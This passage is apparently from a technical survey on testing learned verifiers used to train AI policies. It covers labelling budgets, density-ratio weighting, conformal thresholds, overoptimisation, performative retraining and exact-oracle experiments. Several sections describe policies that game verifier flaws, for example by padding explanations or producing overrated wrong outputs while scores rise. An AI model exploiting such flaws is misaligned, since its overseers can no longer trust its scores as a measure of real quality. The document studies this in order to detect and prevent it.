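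A team that wants to measure false rejections or the false acceptance rate should label a random sample of the rejected outputs in addition to accepted outputs. False rejections occur only among rejected outputs, and the false acceptance rate depends partly on how many wrong solutions the verifier rejected.

Comparing two policies takes a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

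7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels from each policy. About 89 accepted outputs from each would reveal the rise from 3.5% wrong to 15.6%. The same formula gives the size of the relabelling test for changes in the labelling rule. A gap as wide as the one Mang and colleagues found in the validity of right answers, 86% against 52%, needs about 25 right answers from each policy. A gap of 90% against 85% needs about 680.

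All these figures assume independent outputs. The verifier tends to make the same mistakes on solutions to the same problem, so labelling ten solutions to each of 30 problems gives less information than 300 independent labels would. If its errors on two solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 labels are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. When the team has 300 problems, labelling one solution to each is better.

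### Oversampling the doubtful outputs

A team can often learn more from its labels by labelling the outputs the verifier is most likely to get wrong. Density ratios are a reasonable guide, because the old data provide the least information about outputs with high ratios. The old data are similarly uninformative about any output the coverage check has flagged.

Suppose the team draws 1,000 outputs from the new policy in the four-kinds example and can label only 200. It splits the 1,000 into 200 with a ratio above 5, all of kind C (subtly wrong), and 800 with lower ratios. It then labels 70 from the first group and 130 from the second. On average, the verifier misjudges 42 of the 70 and about 7 of the 130, or 24.6% of the labelled outputs. This is far above the true error of 16.4% because the labelled sample contains too many subtly wrong outputs.

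To undo the oversampling, the team divides each error by the probability s with which it chose that output for labelling:

ε̂_T = (1/N) · Σ e_i / s_i

Here N is the number of outputs drawn, and the sum covers only the labelled ones. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson* estimate. The labelling probabilities are 70/200 = 0.35 in the first group and 130/800 = 0.1625 in the second, so the estimated number of errors is 42/0.35 + 7.15/0.1625 = 164 out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 16.4%. The method resembles importance weighting, except that the team chooses the probabilities and can keep the weights small.

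With this split the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for 200 labels chosen at random. Most of the gain comes from sampling the groups separately, since a split of 40 to 160, in proportion to their sizes, already gives 2.1. Oversampling matters more when a small group contains most of the mistakes. If the verifier is wrong about half of the outputs in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and about 1% of the rest, the standard error is 1.3 points with random sampling, 1.0 with a proportional split and 0.8 with the best split.

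Putting too many of the labels on the high-ratio group makes the estimate less precise. In the first example, 180 labels on that group and 20 on the other give a standard error of 4.1 points, which is worse than for a random sample. If the team labels only high-ratio outputs, it learns nothing about the remaining 80%.

If covariate shift holds and the ratios are exact, old labels can cover the low-ratio group instead. In the example, 1,000 old labels estimate that group's contribution to the target error, 4.4%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and 100 fresh labels on the high-ratio group estimate its contribution, 12%, with a standard error of about 1.0 points. The sum has a standard error of 1.2 points. Getting that from random fresh labels alone would take over 900 of them. This is probably the best use of density ratios in a test, because it drops only the old labels whose weights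 are too large to trust.

### Setting an acceptance threshold from old labels

Many verifiers give scores, and the team sets the minimum score for accepting an output. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose this threshold with a guarantee. To limit false acceptances to a rate α, the team collects wrong outputs that the verifier did not train on and accepts a new output only if few enough of them score at least as high. If the new output is also wrong and comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the rule accepts it with probability at most α.

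The argument fails when the policy changes. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) repaired it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by weighting each old example by its density ratio. Applied to a verifier, their method calculates

p = (w_new + total weight of old wrong outputs scoring at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all old wrong outputs)

and accepts the new output if p ≤ α. Strictly, the ratios should compare the two policies' wrong outputs only. Under covariate shift this multiplies every weight by the same unknown constant, which cancels, so the team doesn't need to know how often the new policy succeeds.

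Suppose the team has 1,000 old labels, 420 of them on wrong outputs: 400 plain mistakes with weight 0.25 and 20 subtle ones with weight 10. For simplicity, suppose also that every subtle mistake scores higher than every plain one. With α = 5% and no weights, the rule accepts a new output if at most 20 of the 420 score at least as high, so it accepts every subtle mistake. That was acceptable for the old policy, because only about 5% of its wrong outputs were subtle. But two thirds of the new policy's wrong outputs are subtle, so the false acceptance rate is 67%.

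With weights, a new subtle mistake passes only if it scores higher than all 20 of the old ones, which happens with probability 1/21. The false acceptance rate on the new policy is then about 3.2%, within the limit.

The new output's own weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p, so p can never be below α if that weight is more than α/(1 − α) of the old total. Here the limit is 300/19 = 15.8, and the rule rejects any output with a higher ratio, whatever its score. After 10 nats of drift with normally distributed log ratios, the rule would reject about 94% of the new policy's outputs this way, even if the 420 old wrong outputs had an average weight of 1. Such a verifier is useless, although the guarantee still holds because a verifier that rejects nearly everything accepts few wrong outputs.

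The guarantee is also narrower than it may appear:

- It limits the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If 30% of outputs are wrong and the rule accepts 5% of those but also only 5% of the correct ones, 30% of the accepted outputs are wrong.
- It is an average over all problems and kinds of mistake, so the rate for subtle mistakes alone can be higher.
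- It covers a single output drawn from the policy. With 20 independent wrong candidates, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
- It requires correct ratios, so it no longer holds for the new policy if the team flattens the weights.

Fresh labels make the ratios unnecessary. With α = 5%, the unweighted rule needs at least 19 wrong outputs from the new policy, or about 63 labels if 30% of its outputs are wrong. The threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores. A threshold set from so few examples varies widely between samples, and there is a 14% chance that the actual false acceptance rate exceeds 10%, so a few hundred labels would be better.

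### Measured declines

Mohsin and colleagues measured how often their verifier rejects wrong patches from sources increasingly unlike its training data. During reinforcement learning, it had practised on *mutants*, which are patches with a small fault inserted on purpose, and on wrong repairs by its own policy. They tested three versions of the model on the same patches:

| Source of the wrong patches | Base model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
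|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of mutation | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Types held out of training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Mutants written by a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Wrong repairs by independent systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The last row is closest to what the verifier would face in use. The verifier accepted between 76% and 80% of correct patches throughout, so the decline comes almost entirely from false acceptances, which rose from 9% to 26% of wrong patches.

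Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift rather than harder errors. The first column makes this doubtful. The base model was not trained on any of these errors, yet its rejection rate fell by 21 points, more than the trained verifier's 17. The later rows therefore probably contain harder errors. Training may still have had some additional effect, since the trained verifier's odds of rejecting a wrong patch fell by a factor of 3.6, from 10:1 to under 3:1, while the base model's odds fell by a factor of 2.5.

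Another of their experiments is better evidence for shift, because it varied the errors used in training. When the model trained only on mechanically generated mutants, its tests caught every mutant on all of the training issues but only 66% of freshly generated mutants. Adding mutants from a strong language model to the training set lowered the first figure to 88% and raised the second to 85%.

A verifier can also seem to have got worse when only the share of correct solutions has changed. The trained verifier's precision was 41.7% on the held-out issues of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but 26.8% on SWE-PolyBench and 24.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Its false acceptance rate was similar on all three, at 12.6%, 11.3% and 12.7%. If it accepted 80% of the correct patches on each benchmark, a drop in the share of patches that were correct from about 10% to 5% would explain the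 whole loss of precision.

They also paired base and trained generators with base and trained verifiers, which is a good design for detecting drift. With the base generator, the base verifier selected a correct patch 52% of the time and the trained verifier 66%. With the trained generator, the figures were 58% and 72%. The base verifier was 14 points behind in both cases, so the experiment shows no sign that training the generator hurt the base verifier more than the trained one. But the base verifier had no specialised skill to lose, because it had never learned to verify the base generator's outputs.

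Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tracked a verifier's error rate during training. They trained one model, without reference answers, to both solve maths problems and check proposed answers. When they froze the verifier and trained only the generator, the verifier's combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections rose above 0.35. When they updated both roles together, the error rate fell steadily. On AIME 2025, the generator's accuracy was 18.2% with joint updating and 9.8% with the frozen verifier.

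This result fits the general pattern of a fixed verifier failing on a changed policy, but it doesn't test a verifier trained on old outputs, because the frozen verifier was the base model with a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator had outgrown it, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results. The share of correct answers may also have contributed. A verifier that accepts a constant 20% of wrong answers and rejects a constant 40% of correct ones has an overall error of 26% when 30% of answers are correct and 34% when 70% are. Separate curves for the two kinds of error would help to distinguish these explanations.

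Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, do report the two separately for a similar method. As their 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in both roles, the share of wrong answers it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed at about 5%. Freezing the verifier reduced first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 69.0% to 64.6%. They don't give the frozen verifier's error over time, so the verifier may have deteriorated or merely failed to improve.

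Pan and colleagues also show why a test should include correct outputs. When they trained a variant without balanced examples, the verifier learned to reject everything. It rejected nearly 100% of wrong answers, so a team that tracked only false acceptances would have thought it almost perfect.

### Corrections that assume fixed error rates

Some methods accept that the verifier makes mistakes and correct for them afterwards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel with a false acceptance rate ρ₀ and a false rejection rate ρ₁. If R is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, the corrected reward is

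(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

On average this equals the true reward, if both rates are accurate and apply equally to every output. The same formula turns the share of accepted solutions into an estimate of the share that are correct.

In the four-kinds example, correcting with out-of-date rates makes the estimate worse. On the old policy, ρ₀ was 4.8% and ρ₁ was 5.9%. The verifier accepts 78.0% of the new policy's solutions, so the formula gives (0.780 − 0.048) / 0.894 = 82% correct. The true figure is 70%, so the corrected estimate is further off than the raw acceptance rate. With the current rates, 40.7% and 6.0%, the formula gives exactly 70%.

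Cai and colleagues propose a second correction that uses only the false rejection rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the training signal of each accepted solution by ρ₁ and that of each rejected one by ρ₁ − 1. On average, the policy update points in the right direction, but its length is proportional to 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In the example, this factor falls from 0.89 to 0.53 as the policy drifts, although ρ₁ barely changes.

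They keep ρ₁, the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects, current by rechecking a random fraction q of the rejected outputs with a small language model. Dividing the number of reversals by q estimates how many correct outputs were rejected. For example, suppose a checker accepts 600 outputs and rejects 400, and rechecking 40 of the rejected ones (q = 0.1) reverses 6. Then about 60 correct outputs were rejected, and ρ₁ is 60/660 = 9.1%, counting all accepted outputs as correct. They use a moving average of recent checks to follow the policy as it changes. For three models, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.8 points higher with this correction than with the uncorrected checker.

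Those experiments used a rule-based checker, and the estimate of ρ₁ assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Learned verifiers do accept wrong answers, and these are the errors that drift is most likely to increase, so a team using one would need to recheck accepted outputs as well.

Even current error rates may not be enough, because a correction with a single ρ₀ treats all wrong outputs alike. In the example, the verifier accepts 2% of plain mistakes and 60% of subtle ones. Every accepted solution gets the same corrected reward, so subtle mistakes still earn more on average than plain ones. Cai and colleagues tested their corrections with rates that were wrong by up to 10 points, and the second correction was little affected, but the simulated errors were still assigned to outputs at random. They acknowledge that real error rates may depend on the content.

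### When to retest

A verifier still needs to be tested when its scores are rising. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts without safeguards. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy at following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They point out that a verifier has to be calibrated on the current policy's outputs, not just on a held-out set.

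The total variation bound, with the last policy tested as the source, gives a strict criterion as long as the labelling rule hasn't changed. With w now the ratio of the current policy's probability to the tested policy's, the total variation is the average over the current policy's outputs of

max(0, 1 − 1/w)

This quantity always lies between 0 and 1, so 400 unlabelled outputs are enough to estimate it with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If the last test found an error below 8% and the team can tolerate 15%, it should retest before the total variation reaches 7%. For long solutions, training is likely to exceed such a limit almost immediately, so the team then needs a warning that takes less work.

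A spot check of 100 accepted outputs can help a team decide when to repeat the full test. If 15% of accepted outputs were wrong at the last full test, the team could run a new one whenever the spot check finds 23 or more wrong. This rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and detects a doubling to 30% about 95% of the time.

A workable rule is to run a full test:

- whenever the team replaces the generator, changes the sampling settings or changes the labelling instructions
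- whenever the total variation since the last test uses up the remaining tolerance, if the outputs are short enough for this to be informative
- whenever a spot check raises an alarm, or the share of accepted or flagged outputs changes by more than chance would explain

The team should run spot checks at regular intervals during training, and more often if the policy trains on the verifier's scores, because that training rewards outputs the verifier wrongly scores highly. Labels from a finished test can go into the verifier's training data, but the team will need new labels for the next test.

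## When the policy is optimised against the verifier

Training a policy on a verifier's scores makes the target distribution depend on the verifier. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each output by e^(r/β), where r is the verifier's score, so scoring an output too highly makes it more common.

A verifier with a tiny average error on old outputs can still produce a bad policy. Retraining the verifier also changes the policy it will judge next.

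### A rare mistake with a high score

Suppose half of the source policy's solutions are correct, and the verifier scores them 0.8. One kind of wrong solution appears once in 100,000 samples and scores 1.0. The rest are also wrong and score 0.2. If the verifier accepts anything above 0.5, it is wrong on only 0.001% of the source policy's outputs.

With β = 0.02, the rare kind's advantage of 0.2 over correct solutions multiplies its relative probability by e^(0.2/0.02) = e^10, or about 22,000. The relative weights in the optimised policy are

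- rare wrong kind: 0.00001 × 22,026 = 0.220
- correct solutions: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- other wrong solutions: 0.5 × e^(−30), which is negligible

The rare kind makes up 0.220 / 0.720 = 31% of the optimised policy's outputs. The table shows how the policy changes as the penalty weakens.

| KL coefficient β | KL divergence (nats) | Average verifier score | Correct solutions | Rare wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
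| No optimisation | 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.772 | 95.3% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.800 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.803 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 3.39 | 0.861 | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 1.000 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The verifier's average score rises all the way down the table, while the share of correct solutions rises and then collapses. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, they optimised policies against a learned reward model, evaluated them with a stronger one and measured how the gap between the two models' scores grew. The stronger model was also learned, so it was only a stand-in for true quality.

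The rare kind becomes as common as correct solutions when

β = (score advantage) / ln(correct share / rare share) = 0.2 / ln(50,000) = 0.0185

where both shares are the source policy's. If the mistake were ten times rarer, this value would fall only to 0.0152. Rarity offers little protection because it enters through a logarithm, while the score advantage enters directly.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose the verifier made the opposite mistake and gave a score of 0.2 to a rare kind of *correct* solution. Its source error would still be 0.001%, but the optimised policy would almost never produce that kind of solution, so the verifier's error on the policy's outputs would be close to zero. The drawback is that the policy would never learn to use the technique in those solutions.

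The table describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. A policy can be rewarded for the rare kind of solution only after producing one, and the source policy produces one per 100,000 samples on average. Best-of-n selection is even less likely to find it. With n = 100, only 0.1% of the selected solutions are of the rare kind, and reaching 31% would take about 36,500 candidates per problem. But the example supports the criticism that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* makes of KL-based results, because the failure rate here is 31% at a divergence of 3.4 nats, which is small for a long solution.

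### Bounds before and after optimisation

The earlier change-of-measure bounds hold for any policy that the source covers, however the team arrived at it. For the policy at β = 0.02, the second moment of the density ratio is about 9,350, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the target error is

√(9,353 × 0.00001) = 0.306

This matches the true error to three decimal places, because every mistake has the highest ratio.

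A bound calculated before optimisation does not cover the optimised policy. At β = 0.05, the second moment is only 2.1, which gives a bound of 0.46%, and the true error is 0.1%. If the team then lowers β to 0.02, that bound still holds for the old policy but gives no guarantee for the new one.

Sampling from the optimised policy reveals the problem quickly. With 100 outputs, the team can estimate the second moment as about 9,350, with a standard error of 1,400. Ten random outputs have a 97% chance of including at least one of the rare kind, so even a very small set of fresh labels would be enough to detect the problem.

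A set of 1,000 old outputs has a 99% chance of containing no example of the rare kind. Suppose it contains none, and the team tries to predict how the optimised policy will behave by weighting each output by e^(r/β) and dividing by the average weight. Correct solutions then get a weight of about 2 and wrong ones almost 0, so the team predicts that the optimised policy will be right every time. The KL divergence appears to be 0.69 nats. The effective sample size appears to be 500, but it is actually 0.1.

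If the team has already trained the policy and can compute exact ratios, the weights on the same old outputs average 0.69 instead of 1. The team can tell from this gap that 31% of the policy's outputs are of a kind missing from the old data, but not whether those missing outputs are right or wrong.

It is possible to calculate a bound in advance if it covers every policy that training could reach. Let p be the source probability of a kind of output and q its probability after training. If the KL divergence is at most K, then

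q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

For p = 0.00001, a limit of 3.4 nats allows q to reach 35%, and a limit of 1 nat still allows 12%. To guarantee that the rare kind stays below 1%, the team would have to keep the divergence under about 0.06 nats, which leaves the policy little room to improve.

A team that picks the checkpoint with the best measured result will tend to pick a lucky one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* has one theorem for a policy fixed before the evaluation and another for a policy chosen afterwards. For a choice among 100 checkpoints at 95% confidence, the second theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 49% larger than the first's. The larger allowance corrects only for luck, so the term for reward-model error still depends on how far the chosen policy has drifted, and more evaluation prompts don't shrink it.

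A team can also look for overrated outputs before training by drawing 300,000 solutions from the source policy and labelling only those that score above 0.9. This has a 95% chance of finding the rare kind and requires only about three labels. Generating that many solutions takes a lot of computation, but it could be worthwhile before a long training run.

### Retraining a verifier that moves its own target

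Once the team has found the rare kind of wrong output, it can add labelled examples and retrain the verifier. A policy trained against the new verifier may then produce more of another kind of wrong output. Suppose a second kind, equally rare, scores 0.98. It makes up 10% of the optimised policy's outputs while the first kind is present, and 14% after retraining has removed the first.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models that change the data they have to predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a verifier with parameters θ, let D(θ) be the distribution of labelled outputs from a policy trained against it. The theory has two ideas of a good solution:

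- A verifier is *performatively stable* if no other verifier has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on the outputs it brings about would return the same verifier.
- A verifier is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on its own distribution.

"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between a stable point and a performative optimum with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so the prediction affects the result. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable point at 0.25. The average squared error there is 0.1875. The performative optimum is θ = 0.333, where the error is slightly lower, at 0.1833. Retraining doesn't find this optimum because each round treats the current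 data as fixed.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges. It requires a loss that is smooth, with constant L, and strongly convex, with constant γ. It also requires limited sensitivity: changing the parameters by a distance d may move the distribution by at most s · d, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

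s · L / γ

If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point by a factor of about 1,000. For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which the condition fails and retraining never converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that convergence is not guaranteed without all three.

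A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover a fully fine-tuned verifier. It could cover a linear layer trained with an L2 penalty on a fixed representation. Even then, the finite-sample version needs a number of outputs per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For a representation of 20 numbers, it could easily require 10²⁰ outputs.

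The sensitivity condition still shows how the KL penalty affects retraining. In the rare-mistake example, the rare kind's share changes with its score advantage at a rate of at most 1/(4β). Changing the advantage by 0.01 can therefore move the share by up to 1.25 percentage points at β = 0.2, and by up to 12.5 points at β = 0.02. A weaker penalty makes the policy react more sharply to small changes in the verifier and makes retraining less likely to settle.

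A verifier that can't distinguish two kinds of solution may alternate indefinitely between accepting and rejecting both as it is retrained. Suppose it must give the same verdict to every solution that uses an unusual method. When it accepts them, the policy learns to produce careless ones, and 75% of its unusual solutions are wrong. Retrained on these, the verifier rejects all unusual solutions. The policy then produces only a few, 75% of them correct, and the next verifier accepts them again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which the model alternates between 0 and 1.

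This cycle depends on misspecification. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that if only the frequency of inputs changes, every input keeps some probability, and the class contains every possible rule, then the best prediction for each input stays the same. With unlimited data, the first round of training already gives the stable verifier, and later changes in the policy don't alter it. This agrees with Shimodaira's result for well-specified models.

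When data is limited, retraining on labels from the optimised policy can help even a well-specified verifier. One in 100,000 labelled outputs from the source policy contains the rare kind of mistake, compared with one in three from the optimised policy, because training has made that mistake common.

Hardt's main results are about labels that depend partly on the model, as they can when a verifier supplies some of its own training labels. He analyses language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model, and the same calculation applies to a verifier that draws labels from its own predicted probabilities. If 20% of the labels for every kind of output come from a reliable outside source, each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.8, so 11% remains after ten rounds. If the team also keeps all the earlier self-labelled data, progress is much slower, and it takes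 about 1,000 times as many rounds to cut the error to a quarter.

Without outside labels, the verifier in this calculation doesn't change. This may help explain why self-labelled refreshes brought little lasting benefit in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. It doesn't explain why the peak correlation fell from round to round, because the calculation assumes unlimited data and a class that contains every rule.

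Another limitation of performative prediction, for any verifier used in training, is that its objective is the verifier's loss rather than the quality of the policy. Suppose a verifier scores blank answers 0.1 and everything else 0. With a small enough KL coefficient, the policy trained against it writes only blank answers, and the verifier's squared error on them is 0.01. The verifier therefore has very low performative risk, even though it is useless for training a policy to solve problems.

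### Policy value instead of prediction error

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, evaluate a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to. The rare-mistake example shows how much this measure can differ from prediction error. Suppose the ideal scores are 0.8 for correct solutions and 0.2 for wrong ones. The example's verifier has a mean squared error of 0.0000064 on the source policy, all of it from the rare mistake. A second verifier adds 0.1 to every ideal score, so its mean squared error is 0.01, over 1,500 times as large. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimised policy, so the second verifier still leads to the ideal policy. The first leads to a policy that is wrong 31% of the time.

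Their analysis uses a simplified setting, the *Gaussian single-index model*. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network learns from noisy observations of the reward. Its first layer has to learn the direction, and its second fits the reward along it. The fitted reward defines the optimised policy by the same exponential formula as before, and Higuchi and colleagues call β the *temperature*.

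Both stages of training use exponential weights. The ideal weight for an input is e^(r*/β), where r* is the true reward, because this weighting matches the training inputs to those that a policy optimised for the true reward would produce. Since r* is unknown, the analysis covers weights based on the noisy label and weights based on the scores of an earlier, frozen model.

Let M be the largest absolute true reward in the region under study. A central lemma bounds the true reward lost through errors in the fitted model:

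loss of value ≤ (2 · M · D / β) · (weighted prediction error)

The prediction error is a root mean square under the weighted distribution, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it. D measures how well the weighted training data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. It is similar to the second-moment factor in the earlier bounds, but it depends on the fitted reward, because that reward determines the learned policy.

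The factor 1/β is one reason not to make the temperature too low, and other parts of the bound also grow as β falls. With label-based weights and a reward that has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β requires about 45 times as many samples to keep the sampling term the same, even if D doesn't change. With weights from a frozen model, the worst-case multiple depends on the number of dimensions the network uses, and is about 16,000 for ten dimensions.

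A team therefore has to weigh a low temperature, which may be closer to the one it wants, against a higher one, which makes the learned reward more trustworthy. Higuchi and colleagues define an admissible set of temperatures, for which the bound on the learning error stays below a chosen tolerance. If the desired temperature is outside this set, they choose the admissible one with the smallest penalty for departing from it. The set grows with more samples or a better approximation of the reward.

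The temperature for training the first layer can differ from the one for the final policy. If it is too low at the start, a few high-reward samples dominate before the network has learned the hidden direction. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant temperature, one that doesn't grow with d, is high enough to avoid this. The temperature can be lowered once the network has learned the direction.

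The theory helps in deciding what to measure, but it doesn't give a temperature for a real verifier. The admissible set depends on a limit on D that the theory assumes and doesn't estimate from the training samples. The results are also upper bounds, so they show where the guarantee weakens, not where the policy starts to fail.

Label-based weights also do little about rare false acceptances. In the example, the rare kind is wrong and has a true score of 0.2, so at β = 0.02 its weight is e^30 times smaller than a correct solution's. It would have almost no effect on training even if the data contained several examples. The bound reflects this through an enormous D. Weights based on a model that overrates the rare kind would emphasise it instead, but only if the sample includes it.

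### Experiments with an exact oracle

Most experiments on overoptimisation judge the final policy with another learned model or a test suite, which may have errors of its own. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The task uses access rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, which have 124,416 possible combinations. A language model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it.

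For every decision, the program finds every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the outcome. The true reward combines the precision and recall of the cited features, with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several deliberately flawed verifiers, while the exact program scored every output.

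Each verifier's *selection error*, measured before training, is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. The table gives its true reward after training on unseen access rules, with two figures where two random seeds were run.

| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True reward after training |
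|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the cited features determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
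| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 (on the training rules) | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers cannot penalise unnecessary features. The model learned to exploit this by padding its explanations, and late in training it cited eight features in a case where three were enough. In one run with the second verifier, the verifier's score on unseen rules reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

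The verifier that checked only the stated decision failed in another way. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so nearly all its outputs got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that score too high did more damage than verifiers that score too low, after adjusting for selection error and the share of steps with a learning signal. The ratio of damage was 2.3 in the original experiments and 3.2 in a replication with different software, although the second figure has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The gap was smaller before adjustment, when a verifier that misread 15% of features did about as much harm as one that ignored unnecessary features. The main practical difference is what the team sees during training. The score from the verifier that misread features ended at 0.515, below the true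 reward of 0.678, so the team had a warning, whereas the scores from the verifier that ignored unnecessary features were near perfect.

The replication also found much less damage. The second verifier in the table lowered the true reward relative to exact training in all ten further runs, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Differences in the size of the trained component and in numerical precision did not explain the smaller drop. The starting model's ability mattered in one comparison, where a weak model showed almost no damage but a better-trained version of the same model lost 0.087.

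False rejections can be more harmful than false acceptances, which favour the policy. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who added both kinds of error at random to grade-school maths and found the false rejections more harmful. The two findings are compatible, because a policy can learn to pad its explanations but can't learn to produce errors that the verifier accepts at random. Systematic false acceptances are therefore the greater danger in training, as in the rare-mistake example.

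These experiments are a case of covariate shift, because the true reward for an explanation stayed the same while the mix of explanations changed. Someone who knew the final mix could reweight each verifier's original errors to calculate its final error. But the amount of drift would not have shown which verifiers were dangerous. The verifier that confused related features also changed the model's behaviour, with explanations in one run shrinking from 61 words to 45, yet the true reward rose. Predicting that one verifier would lead to padding and another to shorter, better explanations would have required knowing which mistakes earned a higher score.

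Most of the flawed verifiers were hand-written programs, so the experiments don't show how often learned verifiers have exploitable errors of this kind. The selection-error audit is still easy to adapt to a learned verifier. The team takes pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and counts how often the verifier scores the incorrect one higher.

In the rare-mistake example, pairs drawn at random from the source policy would give a selection error of 0.002%, even though the optimised policy is wrong 31% of the time. The audit should therefore include mistakes that people or other models have written to mislead the verifier, and the highest-scoring outputs from a short trial run of policy training.

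## Training verifiers with guarantees for any solution

An audit can only find the mistakes that somebody thinks to include in it. If the policy trains on the verifier's scores, or retries until the verifier accepts, the team would like a guarantee that holds for any solution the policy writes. Learning theory has several such guarantees, but all of them need strong assumptions about something other than the policy's solutions.

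### Simple and trustable verifiers

Balcan and colleagues study verifiers that check a solution step by step, given the problem and the steps so far, and report the first step they reject, if any.

A *simple* verifier learns from random solutions, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step. It must be right about all but a fraction ε of new solutions from the same distribution. This guarantee breaks easily, because the verifier's feedback can shift the distribution. If the verifier marks step 7 as wrong, a model will probably rewrite that step and try again, perhaps many times, and the rewritten solutions don't come from the training distribution.

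A *trustable* verifier must work on solutions from any policy, though the problems still come from a fixed distribution. On all but a fraction ε of problems, it must accept every proof from a *gold-standard reasoner*, a trusted source of correct proofs, and reject everything else.

Balcan and colleagues can train such a verifier without examples of every possible wrong solution, because they need only those that first go wrong at their last step. For each training problem, they arrange the gold-standard proofs in a tree, so that proofs with the same opening share a branch. At each point in the tree, every step that doesn't continue one of the proofs gives a negative example, made of the correct steps so far followed by that step. Any wrong solution must leave the tree at some step, and its steps up to and including that one form a negative example. A verifier that rejects all the negative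 examples therefore rejects every wrong solution to the problem, whatever comes after the wrong step.

Suppose a problem has one gold-standard proof of 20 steps, and there are 10,000 possible steps. This gives 20 × 9,999, or about 200,000, negative examples, which a program can generate without human labels.

A short proof gives the number of training problems needed for a finite class H when the true verifier is in H and the learner chooses any verifier from H that gets every training example right.

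1. A verifier fails on a problem if it rejects a gold-standard proof or accepts any other solution. In either case, it gets at least one of that problem's training examples wrong.
2. If a verifier fails on more than a share ε of problems, the chance that m random training problems include none of its failures is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The chance that any such verifier in H gets through all m problems is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm).

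Setting this chance equal to δ gives

m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

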